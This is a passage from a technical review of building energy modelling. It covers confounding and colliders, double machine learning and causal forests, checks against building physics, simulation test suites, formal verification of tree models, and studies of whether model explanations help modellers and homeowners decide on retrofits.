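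### Which inputs to hold constant

Adjusting for every recorded variable can create new errors. *Introducing Causal Inference in the Energy-Efficient Building Design Process* (Chen, Abualdenien and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an architect who wants to know how raising the storey height from 3 to 3.2 metres would affect heating. Taller storeys increase the building's volume, wall area and window area, which raises heating use. An analyst who held these three variables constant would remove much of the effect the architect asked about.

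Adjusting for a common effect of two variables, which statisticians call a collider, can also create a false correlation between them. Operating cost, for example, rises with both floor area and the number of occupants. Among buildings with the same operating cost, the larger ones tend to have fewer occupants, even if size and occupancy are unrelated in the city as a whole.

To show how a diagram helps, Chen, Abualdenien and colleagues ran an algorithm that searches for the diagram that best fits 1,000 EnergyPlus simulations of buildings in Munich. It found most of the arrows but not the direction of the one between wall area and window area. The researchers deleted that link because the building's dimensions and its proportion of glass determine both areas.

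They then estimated the effect of the taller storeys on a three-storey building with a ground floor of 300 m². A linear regression that followed the diagram predicted 207 kWh of extra heating a year, close to the 219 kWh from new simulations. Gradient-boosted trees, which had predicted heating with an R² of 0.92, failed to give the right range of changes. However, the researchers had filled in the trees' unknown inputs independently, so the wall areas did not match the buildings' heights. The trees might have done well with recalculated areas, so the test is better evidence that modellers need to know which inputs change together than that the trees are weak.

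In the later study of the Regensburg building, a missing input reversed the predicted effect of insulation. Chen, Sun and colleagues concluded from this that neither an accuracy test nor screening by domain knowledge is sure to catch such errors. They recommend causal analysis when choosing a model's inputs, with particular care over colliders.

### Opaque models inside a causal estimate

The chiller calculation needs only four averages, but with a dozen confounders, such as age, size, climate and income, most combinations would occur in at most one or two buildings. Double machine learning solves this by using the confounders to train two models, one that predicts energy use and one that predicts whether a building has the measure. The analyst subtracts both predictions from the actual values and fits a line to the differences.

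In the chiller example, the first model would predict 40 kWh/m² for a busy building and 15 for a quiet one, averaged over both types of chiller. The second would predict an 80 or 20 per cent chance of an efficient chiller.

| Building | Share of the city | Has efficient chiller (1 or 0), minus prediction | Electricity use, minus prediction (kWh/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, efficient | 40% | 0.2 | −6.7 |
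| Busy, inefficient | 10% | −0.8 | 26.7 |
| Quiet, efficient | 10% | 0.8 | −6.7 |
| Quiet, inefficient | 40% | −0.2 | 1.7 |

The slope of the line is the average product of the last two columns divided by the average square of the third column. This gives −3.33 ÷ 0.16 = −20.8 kWh/m², which matches the effect found by adjustment. In general, the line gives more weight to buildings whose choice of chiller was hard to predict, but here both groups count equally.

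Both models can be random forests or neural networks that nobody can read, because the analyst uses only their predictions. The analyst trains them on one part of the records and calculates the remainders on another, so that details the models memorised do not distort the result. Small errors in the two models add little bias, because the bias depends largely on the product of those errors.

A causal forest estimates how the effect of a measure varies from building to building. An ordinary decision tree separates buildings that use different amounts of energy, whereas a tree in a causal forest separates those in which the measure has different effects. The forest averages many such trees. An owner could use the forest's estimate for a particular type of house without being able to follow the trees.

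Zalipski and colleagues tested double machine learning, but not causal forests, on 50,000 simulated houses based on a German catalogue of building types. They made thorough retrofits more common in older houses, colder places and richer households. Because they calculated each house's energy use with and without the retrofit, they knew the true saving.

They compared double machine learning with simpler methods. One of the simpler methods trains a single model with the retrofit as an input, then compares its predictions with that input switched on and off, as Jain and colleagues did with the ComStock data. Another trains separate models on houses with and without the retrofit and subtracts their predictions. All three methods in the table used random forests.

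| Retrofit | Average true saving (kWh a year) | Average error, double machine learning | Average error, separate models | Average error, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2,020 | 472 | 396 | 429 |
| Windows and roof | 5,976 | 564 | 640 | 719 |
| External walls | 12,696 | 1,159 | 1,279 | 1,831 |
| All of these | 21,500 | 1,008 | 1,178 | 1,559 |

Double machine learning did best on the larger retrofits and worst on windows. It also needed more data. With only 1,000 houses, its average error was 4,480 kWh, more than twice the error of the best method at that sample size.

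An ordinary regression had a much larger average error, 5,702 kWh, which Zalipski and colleagues present as a measure of the bias from ignoring who chose to retrofit. But for the full retrofit, most of the error probably reflects differences between houses rather than a biased average, because the regression gave every house the same saving. True savings from that retrofit had a standard deviation of 13,154 kWh, so even a perfect average would miss a typical house by roughly 10,000 kWh, close to the regression's error of 10,328 kWh.

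The test is also a best case for the causal methods because the researchers recorded every confounder, gave the models each house's U-values and earlier energy use, and left out changes in the occupants' behaviour. With real records, nobody can check the estimate for a single house. Zalipski and colleagues describe a Swiss study by Weber and colleagues (2025) that had more than 100,000 yearly building records but could assess only average effects.

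### Rebound and engineering predictions

Insulation makes a home cheaper to heat, so some households will keep theirs warmer after a retrofit. Engineers usually overlook this rebound effect when they predict a saving, because they assume that occupants will keep the same indoor temperature. In the "prebound" effect, a household that cannot afford to heat its home properly uses less energy before the retrofit than the engineer assumed.

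In the example house, new wall insulation lowers the heat loss coefficient from 200 to 170 W/K. On a 5 °C day, the saving depends on what the occupants do.

| Indoor temperature | Heating before (W) | Heating after (W) | Saving (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C before and after | 2,400 | 1,950 | 450 |
| 20 °C before, 21 °C after | 2,400 | 2,120 | 280 |
| 17 °C before, 19 °C after | 1,800 | 1,780 | 20 |

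A simulation would get all three rows right if someone entered the indoor temperatures, but heat-transfer equations cannot predict what temperature a household will choose. In the last row, the insulation works as designed, but the household saves almost nothing on its bill because it keeps the house two degrees warmer.

Rebound is part of what the insulation causes, so an analyst estimating the insulation's effect on gas use should not adjust for the indoor temperature after the retrofit, for the same reason the architect should not hold wall area constant. An analyst checking the installer's work does need to hold temperature constant, because that question concerns only the building.

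*How Effective is Energy-Efficient Housing?* reports one of the few real experiments, a field experiment in Mexico with homes that had insulation and other efficiency upgrades. It found occupant behaviour that an engineering model had missed. Most households kept their windows open on hot days, which cancelled the benefit of the insulation, and fewer owned air conditioners than expected. The study concludes that the benefits of the upgrades were unlikely to cover their extra cost of $400 to $500 per home.

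### Wall insulation in England

*Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (D'Amico, Pomponi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how wall insulation affects gas use in English homes. It uses the English Housing Survey for 2015 to 2018, with about 12,000 households a year, and leaves out homes that did not use gas as their main fuel. Its causal diagram has 14 measured factors and six unmeasured ones. According to the diagram, adjusting for tenancy (whether the household owns the home, rents privately or rents from a social landlord) is enough to estimate the average effect.

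D'Amico and colleagues found that insulating the walls cuts average gas use for heating by 2,980 kWh a year, or 19 per cent, from about 15,400 kWh. The reduction was 26 per cent for households that spend about 2 per cent of their income on energy, but only 3 per cent for those that spend more than 11 per cent. They conclude that poorer households had been underheating their homes and used the savings to make them warmer.

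This explanation is plausible, but the data are poorly suited to testing it because the gas figures do not come from meters. The researchers derived them from heating costs calculated with BREDEM, an engineering model that assumes living rooms are at 21 °C when the heating is on. A family that keeps its living room at 17 °C to save money therefore appears in the data with the bill for a normally heated home. Such families are in the survey with simulated bills, but the researchers treat the problem as if the families were missing, and argue that their method can correct for it.

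The researchers also used the same simulated costs to calculate the share of income spent on energy. Two households that each spend 10 per cent of a £20,000 income on energy have the same £2,000 bill, whether or not their walls are insulated. Comparing households with equal shares may therefore hide much of insulation's effect, and part of the difference between richer and poorer households could come from how the researchers built this variable.

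For the same reason, the 19 per cent average is not an independent test of engineering predictions, and metered data provide a better one. D'Amico and colleagues cite two earlier studies of cavity wall insulation, which found reductions of 6.9 and 10.5 per cent. Both used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in gas use in comparison homes from the change in insulated homes. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the insulation.

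D'Amico and colleagues suggest that their estimate is higher because it includes older homes with solid walls, where insulation saves more. They add that the earlier studies covered people who had chosen to join government schemes, and may have counted gas for cooking and hot water. The estimate may also be higher because their diagram has an arrow from a home's age to its wall insulation but none from age to gas use, even though older homes often have draughtier windows and floors. It may therefore include savings that come from other features of newer homes.

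In one of three checks, the researchers shuffled the insulation labels among the homes 1,600 times, and the average effect was close to zero, at −5 kWh. In another, they used random subsamples of the data and got an average of −2,936 kWh, close to the full result. Neither of these checks can detect a confounder. Shuffling the chiller labels in the earlier example would also give an effect of zero, because it breaks the link between chillers and cooling demand, but the raw comparison of the real buildings would still be wrong.

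In the remaining check, the researchers calculated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the whole effect. If 75 per cent of energy-conscious households lived in insulated homes, compared with 25 per cent of others, the energy-conscious households would have to use 5,960 kWh less gas (about 40 per cent of average use) for reasons unrelated to insulation. The researchers reasonably consider this implausible. But with the same gap in insulation, a difference in gas use of about 2,700 kWh would reduce the estimate from 19 to 10.5 per cent, and Victorian and modern houses could well differ by that much.

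### Testing the arrows with interventions

The data often cannot show which causal diagram is correct, because several diagrams can imply the same correlations. D'Amico and colleagues therefore relied on theory to draw theirs. Zapata Gonzalez, Meyer and Müller (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Data-Driven and Theory-Driven Modelling*, combine an algorithm with expert knowledge. In both cases, a mistaken belief can end up in the diagram.

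An operator can test some arrows in a causal diagram directly by switching on a heater regardless of the weather and watching what changes. *GRID* (Ehsan, Xia and Ortiz, 2025) describes a system that uses such tests. A statistical test, a neural network and a language model (GPT-3.5) each propose a diagram of how temperature, humidity, air quality, energy use and comfort affect one another. The system combines the proposals and tests the arrows on which the three methods agree least. It keeps a tested arrow if the quantity expected to change does so by more than a set amount in at least one of three trials.

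The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A score of 1 means a perfect diagram.

| Setting | Records only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated room | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Simulated room with noisy sensors | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Simulated room with hidden factors | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Meter and weather data from real buildings | 0.67 | 0.89 |
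| Small physical test room | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Simulation of five connected zones | 0.43 | 0.65 |

These scores probably overstate what an operator could achieve. The system stops as soon as its diagram matches the "true" one, which the researchers drew from their own knowledge. An operator would not have that diagram. The researchers also could not intervene in the real buildings behind the meter data, so they used random forests trained on the records to predict the results of the interventions. Those predictions can be confounded in the same way as any other what-if run. In the five-zone simulation, the system still missed 45 per cent of the true arrows.

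The physical test is more convincing because the system physically switched devices such as a heater and a humidifier on and off, but the test covered only one small space. The scores also measure only whether the arrows are right, not how much energy a change would save.

### Why a readable model can still give the wrong effect

A regression of electricity use on chiller type alone is easy to interpret, but its coefficient has the wrong sign. Double machine learning with two random forests that are not interpretable could estimate the effect correctly from the same buildings if the records include cooling demand. Interpretability and causal validity are therefore different properties, and a decision about a retrofit or control change requires causal validity.

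A reviewer needs to be able to read the assumptions behind a causal estimate. D'Amico and colleagues published a table with a reason for every arrow in their diagram, so an outsider can notice that the arrow from a home's age to its gas use is missing. Publishing the inner workings of a forecasting model would not have revealed that omission. A regulator reviewing a claimed saving would learn more from the diagram, the list of factors adjusted for and the overlap between the two groups than from the weights of a neural network.

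Some confounders, such as how carefully people manage their heating, are rarely recorded, and only an experiment deals with them reliably. Zalipski and colleagues consider it economically and ethically infeasible to assign retrofits to existing buildings at random. That may be too pessimistic for a public programme with more applicants than money. It could choose the first year's homes by lottery and compare their meter readings with those of the homes still waiting. Control changes are easier to test, since an operator can choose between two heating schedules at random each week.

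## Checking a model against building physics, and the limits of that check

An owner planning a retrofit can rarely wait for an experiment and may not have enough records for a causal estimate. An engineer can still check a model's predictions against building physics. These checks take little effort and catch many large errors, even in black-box models. But they require a correct answer for comparison, which simulations and professional judgement do not always provide.

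### Five checks on the example house

Suppose an engineer has a model of the example house whose inputs include the walls' U-value, the weather and the heating.

| Check | Test | What physics requires | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the response | Lower the walls' U-value | Gas use falls | A saving that is ten times too small |
| Size of the response | Halve the U-value on a 5 °C day | Gas use falls by about 12 kWh | A saving that is 10 per cent too small |
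| Limiting case | Leave the heating off for two weeks at 5 °C | The house settles at about 8 °C | Poor predictions in normal use |
| Conservation of energy | Add up a day's heat flows | Heat supplied equals heat lost plus heat stored | Losses attributed to the wrong part of the house |
| Independent simulation | Run the same retrofit in EnergyPlus | A similar saving | A mistake in both models |

The sign check takes two runs of the model and would have exposed the Regensburg network's error about insulation. The engineer should repeat the check in different weather, because a model can respond correctly on a cold day and wrongly on a mild one.

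The hand calculation used in the size check has its own margin of error. When researchers revised the standard assumptions about how easily heat passes between a surface and the air, the calculated heat loss through the windows, walls, doors and roof of a test house fell by 14 per cent, although the house was essentially the same (Judkoff and Neymark, 2013, *Twenty Years On!*). For the example house, the allowance for thermal bridges alone adds about a quarter. A size check can therefore catch errors as large as those for windows in the ComStock comparison, but it cannot settle a disagreement of 10 per cent.

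With the heating off, a house that loses 200 W/K and gains 600 W from the sun and occupants stays about 3 °C warmer than the air outside. A network trained only on data from heated winters might still predict an indoor temperature of 20 °C.

At a steady 20 °C on a 5 °C day, the house loses 72 kWh, about 51 through the fabric and 21 with escaping air. A model that swapped these two figures would still pass an energy-balance check, but it would lead the owner to seal draughts before insulating. Most black-box models predict a single quantity, such as gas use, so the engineer has no flows to add up and can only check the prediction against a few limits, such as that a retrofit cannot save more heating energy than the house uses for heating.

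Comparing a model with a simulation is useful only if the two are independent. If a surveyor has recorded an empty wall cavity as insulated, and the engineer enters the U-value of an insulated wall in both, both may predict the same wrong saving. A network trained on EnergyPlus results will also tend to reproduce any error in EnergyPlus.

### Running a model and reading it

The engineer can run all these checks without looking inside the model, although the conservation check needs separate heat flows. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, recommend similar probing for learned models that stand in for slow simulations. They suggest varying the inputs over their whole range to see whether the overall behaviour is realistic, then looking closely at the most important cases. They warn that many explanation methods have trouble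 with strongly correlated inputs. These checks have the same problem, because an engineer who makes a building taller must also increase its wall area.

An engineer can compare a readable model's parameters directly with a survey, as with the slope of the gas regression. The engineer can sometimes also verify the sign of an effect for every input, as with the non-negative weights in the linear model of the Swiss flat. Probing a neural network shows only how it behaves at the points the engineer tried.

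Cross-validation, the usual statistical test, measures how well a model predicts records it was not trained on, rather than whether it agrees with building physics. The analyst divides the records into, say, five parts, trains the model on four, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. This catches a model that has memorised its training data. But all five parts come from the same buildings under the same operation, so they share the same confounders and the same missing combinations. A model can also pass the physical checks and do poorly in cross-validation, as the simple physical model of the six classrooms might.

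### How BESTEST and Standard 140 test simulation programs

White-box programs need testing too. Judkoff and Neymark note that a modern simulation program may contain about half a million lines of code, so finding mistakes by reading it is impractical. In the early 1990s, the U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the International Energy Agency developed a set of diagnostic cases called BESTEST. ASHRAE adopted them in 2001 as the first part of Standard 140, the software test that American energy codes require. The U.S. Department of Energy counts about 100 states and localities that cite the tests.

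The main cases describe a single room, 8 by 6 metres and 2.7 metres high, and change roughly one feature at a time. Case 400 has no glass, no air leakage and no heat from people or equipment. Case 410 adds half an air change per hour, and case 420 adds a constant 200 W of internal heat. Later cases add south-facing windows, an overhang, a night setback and heavier walls. The air leakage in case 410 should add about 21 W/K of heat loss at sea level, by the formula used for the example house. If a program agrees with the others on case 400 but not on case 410, its developer knows to check the code for air leakage.

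Argonne National Laboratory's *140 User’s Manual for ANSI/ASHRAE Standard 140-2023* (2025) counts 176 cases in the current edition. Some have a mathematical solution, and for the others, developers compare their program's results with those of other programs. Nearly all the acceptance criteria concern the difference between two cases, such as the change in heating and cooling when an overhang is added to the room.

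Agreement between programs does not prove that any of them is right. None of the 176 cases uses measurements from a real building. The original programs also disagreed fairly widely about annual heating, and Judkoff and Neymark suspect that outdated surface assumptions biased some of the published results. ASHRAE claims only that the tests can reveal major flaws or limitations. The tests also don't check whether a modeller will enter the right U-values for a particular building.

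### An equivalent for learned models

Argonne's manual describes data-driven software as unsuitable for these tests. A network trained on one office cannot represent an imaginary room in another climate. An equivalent test would have to cover the whole procedure, from the training records to the prediction.

*A Method to Test Model Calibration Techniques* (Judkoff, Polly and Neymark, 2016) presents a procedure of this kind for calibrated simulations. A tester invents a building, keeps its exact properties secret, and simulates its energy bills before and after a retrofit. The person taking the test receives the earlier bills and a range for each uncertain property, calibrates a model, and predicts the saving. The tester then scores how well the model fits the bills, how close the calibrated properties are to the true ones, and how accurate the predicted saving is. RESNET (2016), an American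 home-rating organisation, published a standard for testing calibration methods that was developed by a group Judkoff chaired. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a similar web service, the Trinity Test, which generates a secret building for each test.

A tester could score a black-box model on its fit and predicted savings, but not on properties it does not contain. The test records should come from ordinary thermostat operation, since most real records do. The test questions should come in pairs that differ by one change, like the paired EnergyPlus runs in *ThermoForce*. For models trained on many buildings, the tester could give the busiest buildings the most efficient chillers and check whether the model still predicts a saving from a better chiller. Some questions should cover combinations missing from the training records.

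Judkoff and colleagues also propose an easy case they call a physics "softball". The simulated building has no air leakage and loses no heat through the floor, and the weather is constantly cold with no sun for one month. Anyone who knows building physics can then work out the overall heat loss coefficient from the heating and the indoor-outdoor temperature difference. A learned model that got this coefficient wrong would be unreliable for judging insulation.

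The test buildings would have to stay secret, because developers who can see them can adjust a model until it passes. Simulated buildings would also leave out much of what real occupants do. Judkoff and colleagues also want tests on measured retrofits, but they found too few homes with good records from before and after the work.

### Proving that a rule holds everywhere

The main weakness of probing is that the engineer may never try the input that breaks a rule. Formal verification removes this weakness. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) applied it to models that predict whether the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The models learned from 7,291 sites affected by the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. Their four inputs were groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking, and distance from an open edge such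 as a river bank.

A collection of decision trees divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and gives one prediction for each. Kumar translated the trees into logical formulas and used a program called a solver to search for an input that breaks a given rule. The solver either finds such an input or proves that none exists within the chosen range. Nobody has to understand the trees to run this check, but the solver needs them in full, so the check would not work on a model that a vendor keeps secret.

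Kumar tested four rules. The first two were that a model should not predict sliding where groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, and that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. The third was that a model should not predict sliding more than 2.5 km from an open edge under weak shaking, and the fourth applied the same limit to flat ground only. Kumar also retrained the models with constraints on whether each input could raise or lower the risk.

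| Model | Accuracy | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | None |
| Boosted trees, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | Shaking |
| Additive model | 80.1% | None |
| Additive model, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Shaking |
| Additive model, all four inputs constrained | 67.2% | All except groundwater |

The constraints reduced accuracy by about 13 percentage points. This is a large loss because always predicting "no sliding" would be right at 58 per cent of the sites, and the constrained trees kept less than half of the original trees' advantage over that baseline. None of the 33 versions that Kumar trained both satisfied every rule and was more than 80 per cent accurate.

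People can read an additive model, but without constraints it broke all four rules. A reader could have seen the error for shaking, because the plotted curve dips where it should rise. The groundwater error was harder to see, because several other curves together added more than the groundwater curve subtracted.

SHAP did not make that fault obvious either. At one site where the prediction broke the groundwater rule, the boosted trees gave a 91 per cent chance of sliding, even though the groundwater was 5.65 metres deep, which should have ruled sliding out. SHAP assigned groundwater the smallest contribution, −0.12 in log-odds, compared with +1.67 for distance, +0.61 for shaking and +0.52 for slope. Kumar argues that an engineer would see a sloping site near an open edge, under strong shaking, and find the prediction reasonable.

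The SHAP values correctly showed that the model gave groundwater almost no weight. An engineer who already knew the 5-metre rule could have read the −0.12 as a warning. But a ranking draws attention to the inputs at the top, and the problem here was that the model gave groundwater too little weight.

Some violations are less serious. Kumar tried 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs without finding a breach of the distance rule, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The breach lay within 5 metres of the 2.5 km limit, with a predicted chance of 54 per cent. The limit is a judgement based on local records, so a breach this close to it has little practical importance. The solver reports any breach, so an engineer still has to decide which ones matter.

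The same method could check whether boosted trees like those in the ComStock study ever predict higher energy use for a more efficient chiller. Correcting the model would be harder. In the earlier chiller example, the best forecasts from chiller type alone are 28.3 kWh/m² for efficient chillers and 26.7 for inefficient ones. If a developer constrains the model so that it never predicts higher use for efficient chillers, its best forecast is 27.5 for both. The model then passes the sign check, but its forecasts are slightly worse and it predicts that a new chiller saves nothing, when the true saving is half. To fix this, the developer needs to add cooling demand as an input.

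Something similar may explain part of Kumar's loss of accuracy. None of the four inputs describes the soil, so the unconstrained models may have used them as substitutes for soil data. In the Swiss flat, by contrast, the model's physical structure did not reduce accuracy on new data. Enforcing a rule therefore lowers a model's accuracy more when more of that accuracy comes from patterns that break the rule.

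### The performance gap

Engineers often treat a physics-based prediction as the correct answer when they check a learned model. In its press release *Tighter building controls and better education needed to achieve government global warming targets*, the University of Bath states that many British non-domestic buildings use twice as much energy as predicted.

Much of this gap comes from assumptions and omissions rather than faulty physics. In *Model answer*, Diamond and Das Bhaumik, two partners in a British modelling consultancy, point out that many of the predictions come from compliance calculations, which assume standard use and leave out some equipment. Occupants also matter a great deal. In *Sensitivity analysis of heating a typical UK dwelling and implications for retrofit design*, Simpson, Childs and Whyte (2021) find that the thermostat setting influences heating demand more than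 any other input, including the building fabric. In the example house, setting the thermostat 2 °C lower cuts the heating load on a 5 °C day by 17 per cent, almost as much as halving the walls' U-value.

A commentary in the journal *Buildings and Cities* reports that most users trust simulation to show the scale of differences between designs, while most modellers agree that it does not predict actual performance. An engineer checking a model trained on meter readings against a simulation should therefore compare their estimates of how a change to the building affects energy use, not their estimates of total use. If the totals disagree, the trained model may well be closer.

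### Calibrated simulations with the wrong parameters

Adjusting a simulation's inputs until it matches the bills reduces the gap, but, as with the example house, the wrong inputs can match equally well. Judkoff and colleagues describe a common shortcut that leaves the inputs alone and scales the saving instead:

calibrated saving = predicted saving × (actual bills ÷ predicted bills)

Suppose a simulation predicts that a house uses 15,000 kWh of gas a year and that wall insulation would save 3,000, but the bills show only 10,000. Scaling the predicted saving by the ratio of billed to predicted use gives 2,000 kWh. This is about right if the boiler is more efficient than the modeller assumed, because a better boiler reduces both figures in proportion. If the bills are low because the walls are already insulated, the true saving is much smaller. The adjusted simulation matches the bills exactly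 in both cases.

In *Evaluating different levels of information on the calibration of building energy simulation models*, Cheng, Tekler and colleagues (2024) calibrated a model of a test building six times. They started with its geometry and then added equipment ratings, the conductivity of the walls, air leakage, fan power and finally data from the heating and cooling system. The extra information changed the projected savings by up to a factor of two. Yet some models that failed ASHRAE's accuracy thresholds still led to the right choice of retrofit, so the thresholds were a poor guide to whether a model was good enough for that decision.

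Other evidence is more favorable to the thresholds. *Suitability of ASHRAE guideline 14 metrics for calibration* compared output errors with input errors across many calibrations and concluded that the two standard measures, CV(RMSE) and NMBE, are valid. Even if a closer fit goes with more accurate inputs on average, it can still be misleading for a particular building.

Climate scientists have the same difficulty. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) generated artificial observations from known settings, then tried to recover those settings. The best-fitting settings were far from the true ones, even with longer records. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) suggests requiring both low error and plausible parameter values, but adds that even this may not be enough. For buildings, measuring air leakage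 or boiler output may narrow the possible parameter values more than another year of bills would.

### How well modellers judge what matters

Someone also has to decide whether a model's answer is plausible. Imam, Coley and Walker (2017), in *The building performance gap*, asked 108 building modellers how important accurate values were for 21 inputs, from U-values to occupancy schedules, when simulating a real house. The researchers then changed each input in a simulation based on measurements from the house and ranked the inputs by their effect on annual energy use.

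The modellers' answers correlated little with this ranking. A quarter of them appeared to do worse than someone answering at random, and neither qualifications nor years of experience helped. They also disagreed about which inputs mattered. The conference version, *Are modellers literate?* (2016), gives a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so the modellers as a whole had some idea of the order, but not a reliable one. The trade magazine BD+C reports that some modellers gave savings estimates larger than the house's entire energy use, which a simple energy balance would have ruled out.

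Diamond and Das Bhaumik object that modellers normally use software for such questions because the inputs interact. The effect of wall insulation, for example, depends on internal heat gains and ventilation. This is a fair defence of modellers' design work but a less convincing one of their ability to check other models, because an engineer who glances at a SHAP ranking and finds it reasonable relies on the same unaided judgement. Diamond and Das Bhaumik agree that good instincts help modellers catch errors.

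The study's "correct" ranking also came from a simulation, so some of it could be wrong if the simulation's calibrated inputs were wrong. Ranking 21 inputs is much harder than knowing that insulation should reduce heating, so the results do not show that modellers would miss an effect in the wrong direction. They are a good reason to calculate the size of an effect instead of guessing it. The University of Bath adds that modellers rarely find out how their buildings performed, which gives them little chance to improve their guesses.

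### Correct surprises and plausible errors

An engineer who judges a model by expectation can reject it for a correct prediction. Suppose the owner of the example house replaces old lamps with LEDs that give off 100 W less heat on average. On a 5 °C day, the heating must then supply 2,500 W instead of 2,400 W. A model that predicts higher gas use after the upgrade is correct, but an engineer who expects every efficiency measure to cut gas use might report a fault. Similarly, in the British trial of measured heat loss, most homes lost less heat than their surveys implied, so anyone who trusted the surveys would have dismissed the measurements.

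Plausible errors are more dangerous than obvious ones because people are less likely to investigate them. If a model predicts twice the true saving from wall insulation, the direction of the effect is still right, and the forecast may look like good news. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing down the direction and range of sizes they expect before they run the model, then investigating the results outside that range and a few of those inside it.

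Developers can also make a model agree with expectations without making it more accurate. In the Piedmont study, the researchers removed unusual homes, and the curve for exposed surface then rose as they expected. They had reason to distrust the sparse data, but they had used the curve to decide which homes to remove, so its new shape was not independent evidence that the model was right.

When a model and a hand calculation disagree, a measurement may show which is right. The example house should cool from 20 °C to about 18.2 °C if the heating stays off for eight hours at 5 °C outside. If its heat loss coefficient were 300 W/K instead of 200 W/K, it would cool to about 17.2 °C. A heavier structure would slow the cooling and could hide the extra heat loss, so the engineer would also need to meter how much heat keeps the house at a steady temperature.

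## Whether explanations help people make better decisions

Imam and colleagues found that building modellers often misjudge which inputs matter most. An explanation might correct these misjudgements, or it might lead modellers to accept a wrong prediction. To find out which, researchers have to give people explanations and check their decisions. Studies of building energy models have mostly asked people for their opinions of the explanations instead.

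### A survey of 137 people

In *Leveraging explainable AI for informed building retrofit decisions* (2024), Leuthe, Mirlach and colleagues knew of no earlier building study that had tested explanations on the people meant to use them. They started with records of 25,000 German one- and two-family houses and kept 20,421 after removing outliers and incomplete entries. They trained a neural network, a decision tree, a linear regression and a symbolic regression program called QLattice to predict annual energy use per square metre from 22 features, such as living area, year of construction and type of glazing.

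They then showed 137 people the three simpler models and four explanations of the neural network. For each, participants rated four statements from 1 to 7. The statements were about understanding the explanation, finding it satisfying, trusting the predictions, and feeling confident in retrofit advice based on the explanation.

| Model or explanation | Model's error on test houses (RMSE, kWh/m²) | Satisfaction | Perceived trust | Overall |
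|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 45.33 | 5.65 | 4.77 | 5.21 |
| Linear regression | 45.55 | 5.42 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| Neural network with partial dependence | 43.67 | 5.10 | 4.92 | 5.01 |
| Neural network with SHAP | 43.67 | 4.92 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Neural network with LIME | 43.67 | 4.78 | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Neural network with accumulated local effects | 43.67 | 4.61 | 4.49 | 4.55 |
| Symbolic regression | 45.49 | 4.33 | 4.22 | 4.28 |

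The neural network's error was about 4 per cent lower than the other models'. For a house of 217 m², the average size in the data, the typical error was about 9,500 kWh a year instead of 9,900, a difference few owners would notice. The gap might be wider with better data, since the records didn't include the occupants' habits or the insulation of some parts of the houses. In Piedmont, the gap between a single decision tree and an ensemble of trees was much larger.

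Participants rated the decision tree and the linear regression highest overall, but partial dependence scored highest on trust. Some of the differences near the top were not statistically significant. Leuthe and colleagues conclude that explanations make the neural network about as explainable as the readable models. But nobody rated the network without an explanation, so the survey cannot show whether the explanations improved people's opinion of it.

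Accumulated local effects scored 9 per cent lower than partial dependence, although it is the safer method when inputs are correlated. Participants could not have considered this, because the survey did not describe the methods' limitations. The 15 participants who called themselves machine-learning experts rated the decision tree 5.85 and accumulated local effects 4.13, a wider gap than the 4.84 and 4.54 given by the 50 participants with no knowledge of machine learning.

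The researchers asked participants to answer as homeowners would, though most were not homeowners facing a decision. Their average age was 30, only 17 per cent were over 40, and more than half had a university degree.

The survey also had no right or wrong answers. The linear regression, for example, has a coefficient of −12.7 kWh/m² for triple glazing. The owner of a 100 m² house could understand that number and expect new windows to save 1,270 kWh a year, but the coefficient may be confounded, for instance by how owners heat their houses. Someone who felt confident in retrofit advice based on it would have rated the regression highly and might still have chosen the wrong retrofit.

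### A chat assistant for energy experts

Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Assistant*, tested explanations on people who work in building energy. Their system lets a user ask about a model in ordinary language. A language model turns the question into a command, such as a request for the SHAP values of one prediction, and conventional software does the calculation. On two overlapping sets of 100 test questions, the best language model chose exactly the right commands 94 and 93 per cent of the time. The language model can still misread a question, in which case the user might get a correct answer to a different one.

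Three specialists with 10 to 20 years in the energy sector compared the assistant with a conventional dashboard. Both gave access to the same model, which forecasts an office building's hourly electricity use from indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and consumption in the previous hour. Each specialist answered five questions with each tool. Together they got 14 of 15 right with the dashboard and all 15 with the assistant. All three gave the assistant top marks for ease of use and said they would use it again. They rated their trust in its outputs and their understanding of how it works between 3 and 5 out of 5.

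Everyone used the dashboard first, so practice may have helped them when they used the assistant. Most of the questions also only required looking something up, such as the prediction for a given hour, the input that contributed most, or the size of the error. One question was how the prediction would change at an indoor temperature of 20 °C, which a specialist could answer correctly from the model's output even if the real building would respond differently. Krjutškov and colleagues interpret the moderate trust ratings as a sign of appropriate caution, but showing that would have required including some bad predictions and checking whether the specialists rejected them.

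### Language models that describe a controller's decisions

Other researchers have used language models to explain a control system's actions. Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems*, simulated a small office in Tucson, Arizona, with a controller that could cool a room before an hour when cooling power was limited. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received the controller's data and SHAP values and wrote an explanation for each hour.

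The researchers found that GPT-3.5 correctly classified all 744 hours of August as having advance cooling, a coming limit but no advance cooling, or no limit. Its instructions included the rules for telling these apart, so the task mainly required comparing numbers with thresholds. The researchers checked the explanations for only three days, and report that the reasons given for the classifications were correct.

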